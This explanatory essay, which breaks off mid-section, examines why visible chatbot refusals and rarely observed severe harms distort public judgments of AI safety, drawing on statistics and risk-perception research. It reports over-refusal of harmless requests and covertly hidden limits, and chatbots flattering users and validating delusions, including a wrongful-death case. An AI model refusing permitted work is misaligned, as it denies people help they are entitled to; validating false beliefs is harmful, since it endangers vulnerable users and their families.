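# Why visible refusals and invisible harms distort public judgments of AI model safety

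## What can the public see of a chatbot's safety, and what stays hidden?

An AI chatbot's safety is how well it avoids causing or contributing to harm, whether to its user or to anyone else. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from a vast amount of existing text. Companies then train these models further to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. Hardly anyone outside those companies can measure directly how safe the chatbots are. People judge from their own conversations, screenshots that others post, news stories and published tests, and these sources reveal some failures far more readily than others.

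Two invented conversations show what the public can and cannot see. In the first, a programmer asks a chatbot how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. The chatbot replies that it cannot help with killing. She posts a screenshot with a joke, and by evening a few thousand people have formed an opinion about the company's approach to safety.

A man asks a chatbot about a pattern he has noticed in the licence plates on his street, and it calls the observation perceptive. He comes back most evenings for five weeks. The pattern grows to include his employer and his sister, and the chatbot keeps treating it as a discovery. He gives several of its answers a thumbs-up. He has stopped returning his sister's calls, but he has no complaint about the chatbot and posts nothing about it.

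Both have real counterparts. In *Silenced by Design*, El Touny (2026) describes asking Microsoft's Copilot to summarise a public magazine article and a public think-tank report on the use of AI in the war in Gaza. Copilot declined, citing "blocked content", while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok produced summaries. She published the screenshots, and Copilot declined again when she repeated the request before submitting her paper. In CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* (2026), a report on ChatGPT users and AI delusions, Micky Small, 54, recalls going to the beach one evening in April 2025 for a sunset date with a writer named Aven, who never came. Small could notice that her belief was false because it involved a specific time and place, but many false beliefs are never tested that way.

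### Refusals, flattery and harm

A *refusal* is a response in which a model openly declines all or part of a request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a paper from OpenAI (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), gives an example of a "hard refusal" in which a model is asked how to make a bomb and replies "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that". Some researchers use the word more broadly. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a study of people seeking mental health support from chatbots, also counts implicit refusals, where the model changes the subject without declining anything. That suits the study's purpose, since a person in distress may feel rebuffed either way. Openness matters more when considering what the public can see, because a user may never notice that a model has avoided a request.

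An *over-refusal* is a refusal of a harmless request. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a side effect of safety training, in which models reject benign requests that look unsafe. The programmer's question about Python comes from *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which uses it to show how a harmless question can be refused because its wording resembles a harmful one. The question contains "kill", and "Python" can be misread as the snake. In another example, from Al Hasan and Biswas's *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a user wrote of being proud to be Jewish, and Meta's Llama-3-8B declined to respond on the grounds that its answer might seem discriminatory.

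Al Hasan and Biswas also give the idea a formal definition, and it helps in seeing what a refusal count leaves out. They sort responses into refusals, safe compliance and unsafe compliance, and define two rates:

- Over-refusal rate = P(refusal | benign prompt), the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses.
- Harmful compliance rate = P(unsafe output | toxic prompt), the share of harmful prompts that draw unsafe content from it.

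The rates have different denominators. An overall refusal rate combines both kinds of prompt, so it can rise because a model has become better at refusing dangerous requests or because it has become worse at recognising innocent ones. Neither rate includes unsafe answers to prompts that look benign. The man with the licence plates received such answers, because a filter would not have flagged any of his requests and the chatbot did not refuse them.

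A *safe completion* is a response that helps within safety limits instead of declining outright. Under the OpenAI policy that Yuan and colleagues describe, a user who asks which methods work best for car thieves may get a broad overview of commonly known methods, but not the details needed to use them. To train a model to answer like this, they score each response from 0 to 1 for both helpfulness (h) and safety (s), and use the product, r = h × s, as the reward. A thoroughly unsafe answer gets no reward however useful it is, and a safe but useless one gets little. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of research that is moving from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives.

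Safe completions are hard to capture in a screenshot because someone who receives three useful paragraphs may not realise that the model left out a fourth. A fall in visible refusals therefore does not necessarily mean that a company has relaxed its limits.

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use a narrower definition in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, counting only agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. Under that definition, a model is sycophantic if it confirms a mistaken calculation or accepts the premise of a question about why so-called experts lie about climate change. They note that other researchers include emotional validation, uncritical moral endorsement and excessive praise for a user's work. The broader definition fits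 the subject better because a reply can encourage someone to make a bad decision without saying anything false.

A *severe harm* is a serious injury to a person, such as a psychotic episode, self-harm or death, to which a model's behaviour contributed. In most publicly known cases, that causal contribution is still an allegation. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) report one such case in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'*. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. Her estate alleges that over months of conversations ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him. The estate also describes him as already mentally unstable when those conversations began, which makes it hard to establish how much the chatbot contributed. OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking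 and did not address the merits of the claim.

Refusals and flattery can both come out of the same training step. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the company adjusts the chatbot towards answers that score well. Training can therefore amplify whatever the raters favour. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, traced an early Anthropic assistant's evasiveness to crowdworkers who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts. The assistant often refused controversial questions and, after one objectionable message, could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. Their remedy was to have a model judge harmlessness against written principles, and to train the assistant to explain its objections. Flattery can come from a different bias in the same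 raters. Shapira and colleagues show that when training pressure is weak, agreement with a false belief changes by about β × Cov(A, r), where β is the strength of the pressure, r is the reward, and A is 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that corrects. If agreeing answers earn more reward on average than correcting ones, the covariance is positive and agreement becomes more common. Raters who like hearing their own views confirmed can create that difference, and OpenAI's account of a 2025 update to its GPT-4o model fits that pattern. Raters score only the text on the screen, so their scores don't reflect what happens to a user weeks later.

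### Who sees what

A refusal takes seconds, and the user can see that it happened. Refusals are also fairly common. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the model's safeguards would trigger in fewer than five percent of sessions on average, which is still many sessions for a widely used product. A severe harm may take months to develop, with nothing to identify it as one, and is so rare per conversation that people can learn almost nothing about it from their own experience. Evidence of refusals and evidence of severe harms also reach different people.

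| Observer | An over-refusal | A severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Recognises it at once and can copy it | Reads every message, but may take the replies for good advice |
| The user's family | Might hear a complaint about it | Notices changed behaviour, seldom the conversations |
| Clinicians | Seldom have reason to hear of it | Meet the patient late, and see chats only if the patient shows them |
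| Journalists | Find screenshots and can repeat the prompt | Depend on relatives, court papers and chats that somebody has posted |
| Outside testers | Can count refusals over thousands of prompts | Can test for dangerous replies, but do not see injuries |
| The company | Holds the conversation and can count refusals | Holds the conversation, and usually not the outcome |
| Regulators | Can repeat the prompt | Depend on complaints, courts and what companies disclose |

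Nobody in the right-hand column routinely has both halves of the record. The company has the conversations, while the family or the hospital knows what happened to the person. The two halves have not been brought together even in the Greenwich case, which is unusually well documented. Soelberg had posted several hours of video in which he scrolled through his conversations. Collins and colleagues report that the videos show ChatGPT telling him that he was not mentally ill and that people were conspiring against him. The videos contain no specific discussion of killing his mother or himself. The public cannot tell whether other conversations do, because it has only what he chose to show, and the estate says that OpenAI declined to hand over the full history. According to her estate, Adams never used ChatGPT and did not know what it was telling her son.

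Companies study real conversations that outsiders can't see. To compare two training methods, Yuan and colleagues drew about 9,000 safety-related prompts from anonymised ChatGPT traffic, generated four answers to each and graded every answer for safety and helpfulness. No outsider could have assembled that sample. But anonymised prompts don't show what their writers did next, so even the company has to infer harm from the text. Clinicians may know a good deal about what happened to a patient, but they have a duty of confidentiality. When Tang and colleagues surveyed mental health professionals about clients' experiences with chatbots, they had to ask them to respect that duty in their answers.

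Journalists rely on the chatbot conversations that reach them, and these are selected in more than one way. Some become public through lawsuits. In October 2026 the legal organisation Tech Justice Law announced three new suits against OpenAI, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old, and published the complaints alongside its press release. A complaint can quote messages that no reporter would otherwise have seen, but lawyers for one side choose the quotations. Others come from social media posts. Tang and colleagues searched news reports and Reddit for refusals in mental health conversations and found mostly bad experiences, but warned that people tend to post about problems and leave satisfactory conversations undocumented. Their warning was about refusals, some of which may have helped the user. It applies more strongly to flattery, because flattered users may be satisfied, as the man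 with the licence plates says he is.

Outside testers can study models directly without waiting for complaints. Al Hasan and Biswas ran 21 publicly downloadable models through four collections of prompts and had other models label more than seven million responses. This method works well for refusals because a refusal can be seen in one prompt and one reply. Tang and colleagues point out that existing refusal benchmarks are usually limited to such single exchanges. A single exchange cannot capture a belief that takes five weeks to harden.

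The left-hand column of the table has an exception too, because a company can decide how visible a refusal is. At its release, Claude Fable 5 openly passed flagged requests about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. Users began posting complaints almost immediately, and Claburn (2026) collected reports of blocks on harmless questions in *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. Anthropic had also covertly limited the model's usefulness for AI research, so users who ran into that limit saw no refusal they could post. It withdrew the policy the day after the release, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune*. In an explanation that Willison (2026) quotes on his weblog, the company said that people can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust and take time to build, whereas invisible ones can be narrower and catch fewer innocent requests. It called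 its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and made the limit visible. By August, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, it had cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology.

### The claim to test

An *observation gap* is the difference between how often a kind of event happens and how often the people judging safety learn of it. The gap looks small for open refusals and large for severe harms. Concluding from this that the public has the wrong idea of which chatbots are safe requires three further claims, each of which could be false.

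**People give refusals too much weight as evidence of safety.** Here, "too much" means more than is justified by how well refusals predict whether a model will contribute to severe harm. The error could run in either direction, since one person may read frequent refusals as proof of caution and another as proof of a badly made product. But people may find refusals annoying without drawing any conclusion about safety from them. Or the models that refuse readily may also be the least likely to reinforce a delusion, in which case refusals deserve the attention they get.

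The claim that people give severe harms too little weight is the more doubtful one in 2026. When the Adams estate sued OpenAI in December 2025, the company was already fighting a suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, and seven other suits over suicides and delusions. A type of harm can be hidden in nearly every conversation where it occurs and still be prominent in the news. A reader who has followed several of these cases might well overestimate how common such harms are.

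Better measurement might not change people's judgments. Users and corporate buyers may choose a chatbot by price and ability regardless of the safety figures, and one family's story may influence them more than any measured rate of harm. Careful measurement could also roughly confirm what people had assumed. And if records of conversations and outcomes are kept separately, the figures may remain too uncertain to show which of two chatbots is safer.

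## Why does a frequent signal outweigh a rare one?

Frequent signals outweigh rare ones partly because of arithmetic, which would affect even people who reasoned perfectly. In an example with invented rates, Model A refuses 2% of harmless requests and contributes to severe harm once in 10 million conversations, while Model B refuses 0.5% but contributes to severe harm once in a million. Each user has one conversation a day, containing one harmless request.

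| In one year | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals that one user sees | about 7 | about 2 |
| Chance that one user suffers severe harm | about 1 in 27,000 | about 1 in 2,700 |
| Severe harms among 100 million users | 3,650 | 36,500 |

Nearly all of A's users, and 84% of B's, would get at least one refusal during the year, while hardly anyone would experience a severe harm. If someone had 150 friends who all used B, there would be only about a 5% chance that any of them came to severe harm that year. But if all 100 million people switched from A to B, there would be nearly 33,000 more severe harms a year.

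Assuming a fixed chance of harm per conversation is a simplification, because a delusion may take weeks of conversations to develop and some users are much more vulnerable than others. If harm falls mainly on a vulnerable minority, everyone else's uneventful conversations provide even less evidence about it.

### How much evidence each rate needs

A tester comparing the two models would usually accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference that does not exist, and would want an 80% chance of detecting one that does. For two rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number of conversations to collect from each model is:

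n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. n is about 860 for the refusal rates (0.02 and 0.005) and about 10.6 million for the harm rates (0.0000001 and 0.000001). A person who had one conversation a day with each model would need more than two years to tell the refusal rates apart, and about 29,000 years for the harm rates.

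With those samples, the tester would expect about 17 refusals from A and 4 from B, but one severe harm from A and about 11 from B. The formula is rough when events are so few. Still, a dozen or two events are enough in either case, and collecting them takes about 12,000 times as many conversations for severe harms as for refusals.

If either model handled 100 million conversations a day, the company behind it would collect 10.6 million in under three hours. But the company rarely learns what happened to the user afterwards. If it could trace only one harm in a hundred, it would need about a billion conversations per model, which is still less than two weeks of traffic. Uneven tracing would be a worse problem, because if people connected harms to A ten times as often as to B, the two models would look equally dangerous however many conversations the company collected.

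### What a clean record proves

Most users will never see a severe harm, but that doesn't prove a model is safe. Surgeons may also be tempted to take a run of operations without a disaster as proof of safety. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them of a rule that the statistician Hanley set out in 1983 for calculating how high the risk could still be.

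Let p be the true chance of harm in one conversation. The chance of n harmless conversations in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, if the conversations are independent. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the *rule of three*, which means that if nothing has gone wrong in n trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in n. It works well even for small samples. For 20 trials, it gives 15%, and the exact answer is 14%.

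Eypasch and colleagues examined published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder, none of which had reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. They calculated that the true rate of such injuries could still have been as high as 0.4% or 12%, depending on the series.

A chatbot user who has 365 harmless conversations in a year can rule out only rates of severe harm above about 1 in 120, and Model B's rate is some 8,000 times lower. A tester with 10,000 harmless conversations could lower the bound to 3 in 10,000, but across the 100 million users in the example, that rate would mean about 11 million severe harms a year. Lowering the bound to B's rate would take 3 million conversations without a harm, and reaching A's would take 30 million. Even then, the bound would apply only to conversations like the ones in the test, which are usually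 short.

The rule is a poor way to rank products. Suppose a tester runs 10,000 harmless conversations with A and 100,000 with B. The bounds are 3 in 10,000 for A and 3 in 100,000 for B, so B looks ten times safer only because the tester ran more conversations with it. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that decision makers who use the rule to compare interventions can reach incoherent assessments. The upper bound is also not a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that people should combine the absence of observed events with whatever else they know, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". For example, anyone who knows how many people use chatbots every day can dismiss a rate of 1 in 120 without running a test.

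### When a refusal is evidence of safety

Other knowledge can also turn a common event into evidence about a rare one. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect by multiplying the odds someone initially gave a hypothesis by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose a user has either model A or model B and thinks them equally likely. The model then refuses a harmless request. A does this 2% of the time and B 0.5%, so the likelihood ratio is 0.02 / 0.005 = 4, and the odds move from 1:1 to 4:1 in favour of A. The user's expected rate of severe harm falls from 5.5 to 2.8 in 10 million conversations. After a year with seven refusals in 365 conversations, the odds in favour of A would be about 70:1. The absence of severe harm in those conversations would multiply the odds by only 1.0003.

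In this example, refusals are much better evidence about severe harm than the user's own clean record, but only because the model that refuses more was given the lower rate of harm. If the harm rates were swapped, a refusal would be evidence of greater risk, and if refusals and harm were unrelated across models, it would not be evidence either way. Users can't find out which of these is true from one chatbot, however long they use it, because that takes data on many models.

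There is some evidence that over-refusal is linked to resistance to misuse. According to *PowerBench* (2026), results from XSTest and OR-Bench, two test sets that measure over-refusal, show that models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more safe ones too. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.836 between models' safety scores and their over-refusal rates, where 1 would mean identical rankings. These results give a user who runs into an over-refusal some reason to think the model would also refuse a dangerous request.

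*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on harmful instructions and a matching set of benign ones, and found no statistically significant correlation between safety violations and over-refusals (−0.099). The models with the fewest violations, including Claude and GPT-5, refused benign instructions no more often than much less safe models did.

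These findings are at least partly compatible. Over-refusal was rare in the robotics test, so there was too little variation to reveal much of a correlation. Within model families that had consistently few violations, the more conservative versions did tend to refuse more benign instructions. A refusal may therefore be useful for comparing two versions of the same company's model but nearly useless for comparing companies.

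Poor measurement could also hide a real link between over-refusal and harmful compliance. Al Hasan and Biswas had two models from different developers judge the same responses. The judges' figures correlated at 0.990 for over-refusal but only 0.356 for harmful compliance, and they mostly disagreed about borderline answers, such as those with partial disclaimers or indirect help. This suggests that over-refusal is easier to measure as well as easier to notice. If we treat those correlations as the reliability of the two measures, even a perfect relationship between the two behaviours would produce a measured correlation of only about √(0.990 × 0.356), or 0.59.

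All of this concerns requests that a model should refuse. Sycophancy is a different failing, and a refusal is evidence about it only if models that resist misuse also flatter less. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that misuse-resistant models refuse 2% of harmless requests and other models refuse 0.5%, and that 60% of non-sycophantic models resist misuse, compared with 40% of sycophantic ones. A non-sycophantic model would then refuse a harmless request 1.4% of the time and a sycophantic one 1.1%. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, so a refusal would raise a 50% belief that the model is not sycophantic to 56%. If resistance to misuse were equally common in both groups, the refusal would be no evidence about sycophancy.

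Two things suggest that the link is weak. The man with the licence plates never asked for anything that a model would be trained to refuse. A company can also miss sycophancy when its other checks look fine, as OpenAI did with its 2025 GPT-4o update. According to OpenAI's explanation, its offline evaluations generally looked good and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy.

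### Judging by what comes to mind

People don't usually work out likelihood ratios, and experiments suggest they can make serious mistakes when a problem calls for one. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes a study in which people read descriptions of individuals and judged how likely each was to be an engineer. Some were told the descriptions came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a description belonged to an engineer should have been 5.44 times as high in the first case, but both sets of participants gave essentially the same answers. Observers can make a similar mistake when a refusal seems typical of a cautious company and they don't ask how often less cautious companies' models do the same.

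A year earlier, *Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) had described the *availability heuristic*, in which people judge how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one study, people heard a recording of 39 names. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had the sexes reversed. When asked whether the list had contained more men or more women, 80 of 99 people wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. In another study, most people judged that K, L, N, R and V each appear more often as the first letter of an English word than as the third. All five are more common as the third letter, but words are easier to think of by their first. Rewarding people for accuracy made no difference.

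Availability is usually a good guide to frequency, because common things are generally easier to remember. Someone who can recall six refusals and no psychotic episodes is right to conclude that refusals are more common. They go wrong when they use that memory to answer a different question, such as which chatbot is safer. Availability is a theory about judgments of frequency and probability, so it does not explain that step, but it does explain why most users will think of refusals when they try to answer.

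The same paper also contains the opposite prediction. Tversky and Kahneman describe a clinician wondering whether a depressed patient might attempt suicide. Patients who attempted it are easier to remember than the many who did not, so the clinician may overestimate the danger. They also point out that seeing an overturned car can make an accident seem more likely for a while. By that reasoning, someone who has read about a chatbot user's death may think such deaths are more common than they are.

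### Rare events in experience and in print

How people learn about a rare event seems to partly determine whether they give it too much weight or too little. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students a series of choices between two gambles. Half the students read the outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to sample its outcomes before making a choice that counted.

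In the problem closest to the chatbot case, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by pressing buttons. The students who pressed buttons had mostly stopped sampling early, with a median across the six problems of 15 presses for both buttons together. All 12 who had seen the large loss less often than its probability would suggest took the gamble, while only 6 of the 13 who had seen it at least that often did.

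Small samples tend to leave out rare events. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a source with a 10% chance of some event, the expected count is two, but about 392 people will see it fewer than two times, 285 exactly twice, and 323 more than twice. Across the whole experiment, 78% of the students in the sampling group met the rare event less often than expected. Students in this group also gave more weight to recent draws. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, and the first half predicted 59%. A rare event is less likely to have appeared recently, so this habit would make people underweight it even after many draws.

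Hertwig and colleagues use vaccination as an example. A parent can read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular vaccine. A doctor knows the same figure, but has also given the vaccine to many children and probably never seen a seizure follow. Regular chatbot users are like the doctor because they have had hundreds of uneventful conversations, while people who know chatbots mainly from the news are like the parent. If this *description–experience gap* also applies to chatbots, regular users will worry too little about severe harm and news readers will worry too much.

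News stories create a further difficulty because they rarely include a rate. In the two-model example, A contributes to 3,650 severe harms a year and B to 36,500, and either number is enough to supply reporters with a terrible case. One such story is therefore good evidence that the harm can happen, but almost no evidence about which model is safer. A severe harm found by sampling conversations at random would be stronger evidence on that question than a refusal, because it would be ten times as probable under B as under A.

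Researchers have disputed what causes the experience effect. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, reanalysed the students' choices and concluded that the effect was almost entirely statistical, because the students weighed their evidence normally but the evidence was misleading. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of choice under risk, holds that people overweight small probabilities. When Fox and Hadar used the true probabilities, the theory fitted only 27% of the choices made by students who had pressed buttons. When they used the frequencies each student had actually seen, it fitted 69%, about the same as for students who had read the odds. In a replication with 46 students, people's estimates of the probabilities closely matched what they had sampled.

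Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that sampling error doesn't fully explain the effect. The largest review of the evidence, *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018), partly supports both sides. It pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Sampling error was the biggest cause of the gap, and in 36% of trials people had failed to see at least one of the possible outcomes. But a gap remained in trials where the frequencies people saw were close to the true ones.

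The gap averaged 9.7 percentage points. It was about 20 points when people chose between a risky option and a safe one, and larger still for rarer events. On the same measure, it nearly disappeared when both options were risky. If this applies to chatbots, experience may distort people's decisions about whether to confide in a chatbot more than their choice between two chatbots.

*Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices* (Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur, 2025) complicates the prediction again. In the study, people chose between an option they had read about and one they had sampled, much as a patient might compare a new medicine described in a leaflet with a familiar one. Many real decisions take this form. People weighed probabilities the same way for both options. The paper also cites two analyses from 2016 in which people overweighted rare events they had encountered, and did so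 more strongly than for events they had read about. A woman whose brother became delusional while using a chatbot has first-hand experience of a rare event, and these results give no reason to expect her to underrate it.

Much of this dispute matters less for chatbots than for psychology. In the experiments, a rare event was one with a probability of 20% or less, and a person could expect to meet one within a few dozen draws. At B's rate of one in a million, 99.96% of users would go a year without a severe harm. Their experience would mislead them even if they had no bias, which is Fox and Hadar's point in a more extreme form. More experience won't correct the error, because nobody can have 10 million conversations.

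### How other people change the signal

Most people will learn about severe harm from someone else, if they learn about it at all. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) proposed in *The Social Amplification of Risk* that information about a risk changes as it passes through "stations" such as scientists, news media, campaign groups, public agencies and friends. Each station filters and interprets the information, then passes on a version that may make the risk seem larger or smaller. Their main example of amplification is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. They judged that its radiation would probably kill no one, yet the accident led to stricter regulation, more public opposition and heavy costs for the whole industry. Their examples of the reverse, which they call attenuation, are the public's relative lack of interest in smoking, indoor radon and driving without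 a seat belt.

"The Social Amplification of Risk" suggests that four features of information can amplify a risk: its volume, how much people dispute it, how dramatic it is and what it symbolises. Refusals can generate a lot of information, since one screenshot can prompt hundreds of people to try the same request and post their own. A death linked to a chatbot is much more dramatic, and people may argue for a long time about whether the chatbot caused it. Direct experience can reduce alarm, as it does with driving, and chatbot users have plenty of reassuring experience.

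An event can also matter for what it implies about the future, which Kasperson and colleagues call its signal value. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider concern, because people think they understand trains. A small accident in an unfamiliar system, such as a genetics laboratory, can cause much more concern if people take it to mean that nobody has the technology under control. A strong reaction to the first few deaths linked to chatbots could be reasonable for this reason, even if such deaths are very rare. People may worry less about the current rate than about whether the companies know what their products are doing.

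The framework is better at describing such reactions than at predicting them. Its creators called it "fledgling" and left open whether a full theory could ever forecast the public response to a new risk. One part of it has some experimental support. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe a 2015 study by Moussaïd and colleagues in which people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain, and the risk became amplified on the way. But the framework allows for both amplification and attenuation, so either public panic or public indifference over chatbot delusions would fit it.

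## What do people conclude when a model refuses?

The programmer whose chatbot wouldn't tell her how to kill a Python process might simply be annoyed. She might also trust the chatbot less because it misread an easy question, or decide that it must be very safe if it won't even help with that. She could have any of these reactions without the others, though people often treat them as one. The argument that refusals mislead the public depends on what people conclude about safety, but experiments on refusals have mostly measured annoyance.

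### How much people dislike refusals

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, recruited 480 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant used four chatbots, which covered offensive language, dangerous topics, false information and privacy. With each chatbot, the participant sent two ready-made questions and imagined a harmless motive for one and a malicious motive for the other. "How do vaccines work?", for example, could come from a medical student or from someone writing a speech that falsely calls vaccines harmful. The participant then read a reply that GPT-4o had written in advance and rated it on ten seven-point scales. This produced 3,840 rated replies, in five styles:

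- **Direct refusal** declines without elaborating.
- **Explained refusal** declines and gives a reason.
- **Redirection** declines and offers related information.
- **Partial compliance** gives general information without usable details, and doesn't mention that it is holding anything back.
- **Full compliance** answers the question.

For one group, the chatbots fully answered the questions with harmless motives and used the other four styles for those with malicious motives. For the other group, they did the reverse. The paper's regression coefficients give these average ratings, where 7 is the highest:

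| Reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.5 | 2.3 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 3.4 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| Explained refusal | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Redirection | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Direct refusal | 2.1 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 2.7 |

People rated full answers best on every scale and direct refusals worst. Partial compliance lowered satisfaction by 1.4 points, compared with 3.5 for a direct refusal, and people were also more willing to use the chatbot again after partial compliance than after a direct refusal.

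On average, the imagined motive made almost no difference, explaining 0.04% of the variation in ethical ratings, while the style of reply explained about 22%. But motive did matter for direct refusals, which rated about 4.1 when the motive was malicious and 3.1 when it was harmless, based on adding up the coefficients for each combination of motive and reply. Participants apparently saw more reason to refuse someone with bad intentions, but they still preferred compliance, rating a full answer to a malicious user about 5.8.

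Zheng and colleagues interpret the same regression differently. They conclude from individual coefficients that malicious users reacted worse to refusals than harmless users did. But the motive and the reply together determined which group a participant was in, so those coefficients have no clear meaning on their own. Their sums can be interpreted, and for direct refusals they indicate that harmless users reacted worse.

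The preference for compliance is less alarming than it sounds. The researchers chose questions that look innocent, such as one about the benefits of a balanced diet, and screened the answers for harmful content, so participants were not approving of dangerous instructions. Also, participants were only pretending to be malicious, and the researchers couldn't check whether they stayed in role.

Three of the refusal styles came from earlier work by Wester and colleagues (2024). According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models word their refusals, people in that earlier work found brief denials more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than replies that informed or redirected them. Both experiments therefore support the claim that people dislike blunt refusals.

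### Trust and perceived safety

People can dislike a chatbot's behaviour without trusting it less, and a change in trust can be hard to detect. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a two-phase test of a tool that shows people warnings while they use a chatbot. After using it, participants thought replies were less consistently correct, but their average rating of overall trust in chatbots fell by only 0.07, which was not statistically significant. The researchers then asked them to describe, in their own words, how they approached chatbots without the tool. Of the 32 people whose trust rating had stayed the same, 19 described becoming more cautious or critical. The test involved warnings, not refusals, but it suggests that researchers can miss a real change if they ask only one question about trust.

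Zheng and colleagues did not measure trust or perceived safety directly. Their closest question was on ethical appropriateness, for which participants were told to consider how well the reply balanced being helpful with avoiding harm. Direct refusals scored worst on that scale, although they might have scored well if people admired refusals as a sign of safety. But participants were judging a single reply, not the chatbot as a whole, so they may have disliked a refusal and still thought the chatbot was safer because of it.

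These experiments therefore don't test whether seeing a refusal makes people think a model is less likely to contribute to severe harm, which is central to the argument. A test would be fairly simple. Researchers could show an over-refusal to half of a random sample and an ordinary answer to the rest, then ask everyone how likely the chatbot is to help with an attack and how likely it is to encourage a delusion. They would need both questions because a refusal may be reasonable evidence of how a model handles misuse but almost no evidence of whether it flatters users.

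### Do filters create an illusion of safety?

Some critics argue that public-facing filters make AI look safer than it is. A filter can stop harmful material from reaching the user while the underlying model can still produce it. The public sees the filter working and worries less. Outsiders also see fewer of the model's failures, so a serious flaw may go unrepaired until somebody finds a way around the filter.

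Sceptics reply that the public doesn't reason like this. They doubt that seeing an image generator produce one violent picture would change the mind of anyone who thought it was safe. On this view, enthusiasts already know that these models can be misused but think the benefits are worth it, and most people can tell that a filter leaves the underlying problem in place. People differ in how much that problem bothers them, and sceptics don't think a filter changes this.

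Neither side has measured what people believe. The reply is plausible for people who follow AI closely, but a parent choosing a chatbot for homework may never have wondered what the model could produce without its filter. People who correctly conclude that a chatbot won't explain how to build a bomb could also wrongly assume that the company has dealt equally well with flattery. Even if the sceptics are right about public opinion, a filter could still hide failures from the outsiders who would otherwise report them.

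Refusals could also make people think less of safety work. Many users see filters as censorship or as a way for the company to avoid lawsuits, and each time a company presents a refusal as "safety", the word may sound more like an excuse. One person Tang and colleagues interviewed about mental health conversations called hard refusals "corporate". People who react this way may dismiss warnings about severe harm along with the refusals that annoyed them.

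There is better evidence that researchers equate refusal with safety. Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* that child safety tests widely treat a refusal as the safe response and often report refusal as a safety metric. They asked people who work with vulnerable children whether that makes sense.

### When a refusal does harm

Cha and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners in the United States, many of them social workers, therapists or psychologists. Each read two or three invented messages from young people in difficulty, each with two real chatbot replies. Several thought refusing could make things worse. One described a child who has always heard there is nobody to lean on and who finally asks for help. If the chatbot turns the child away, she said, it confirms that asking is pointless.

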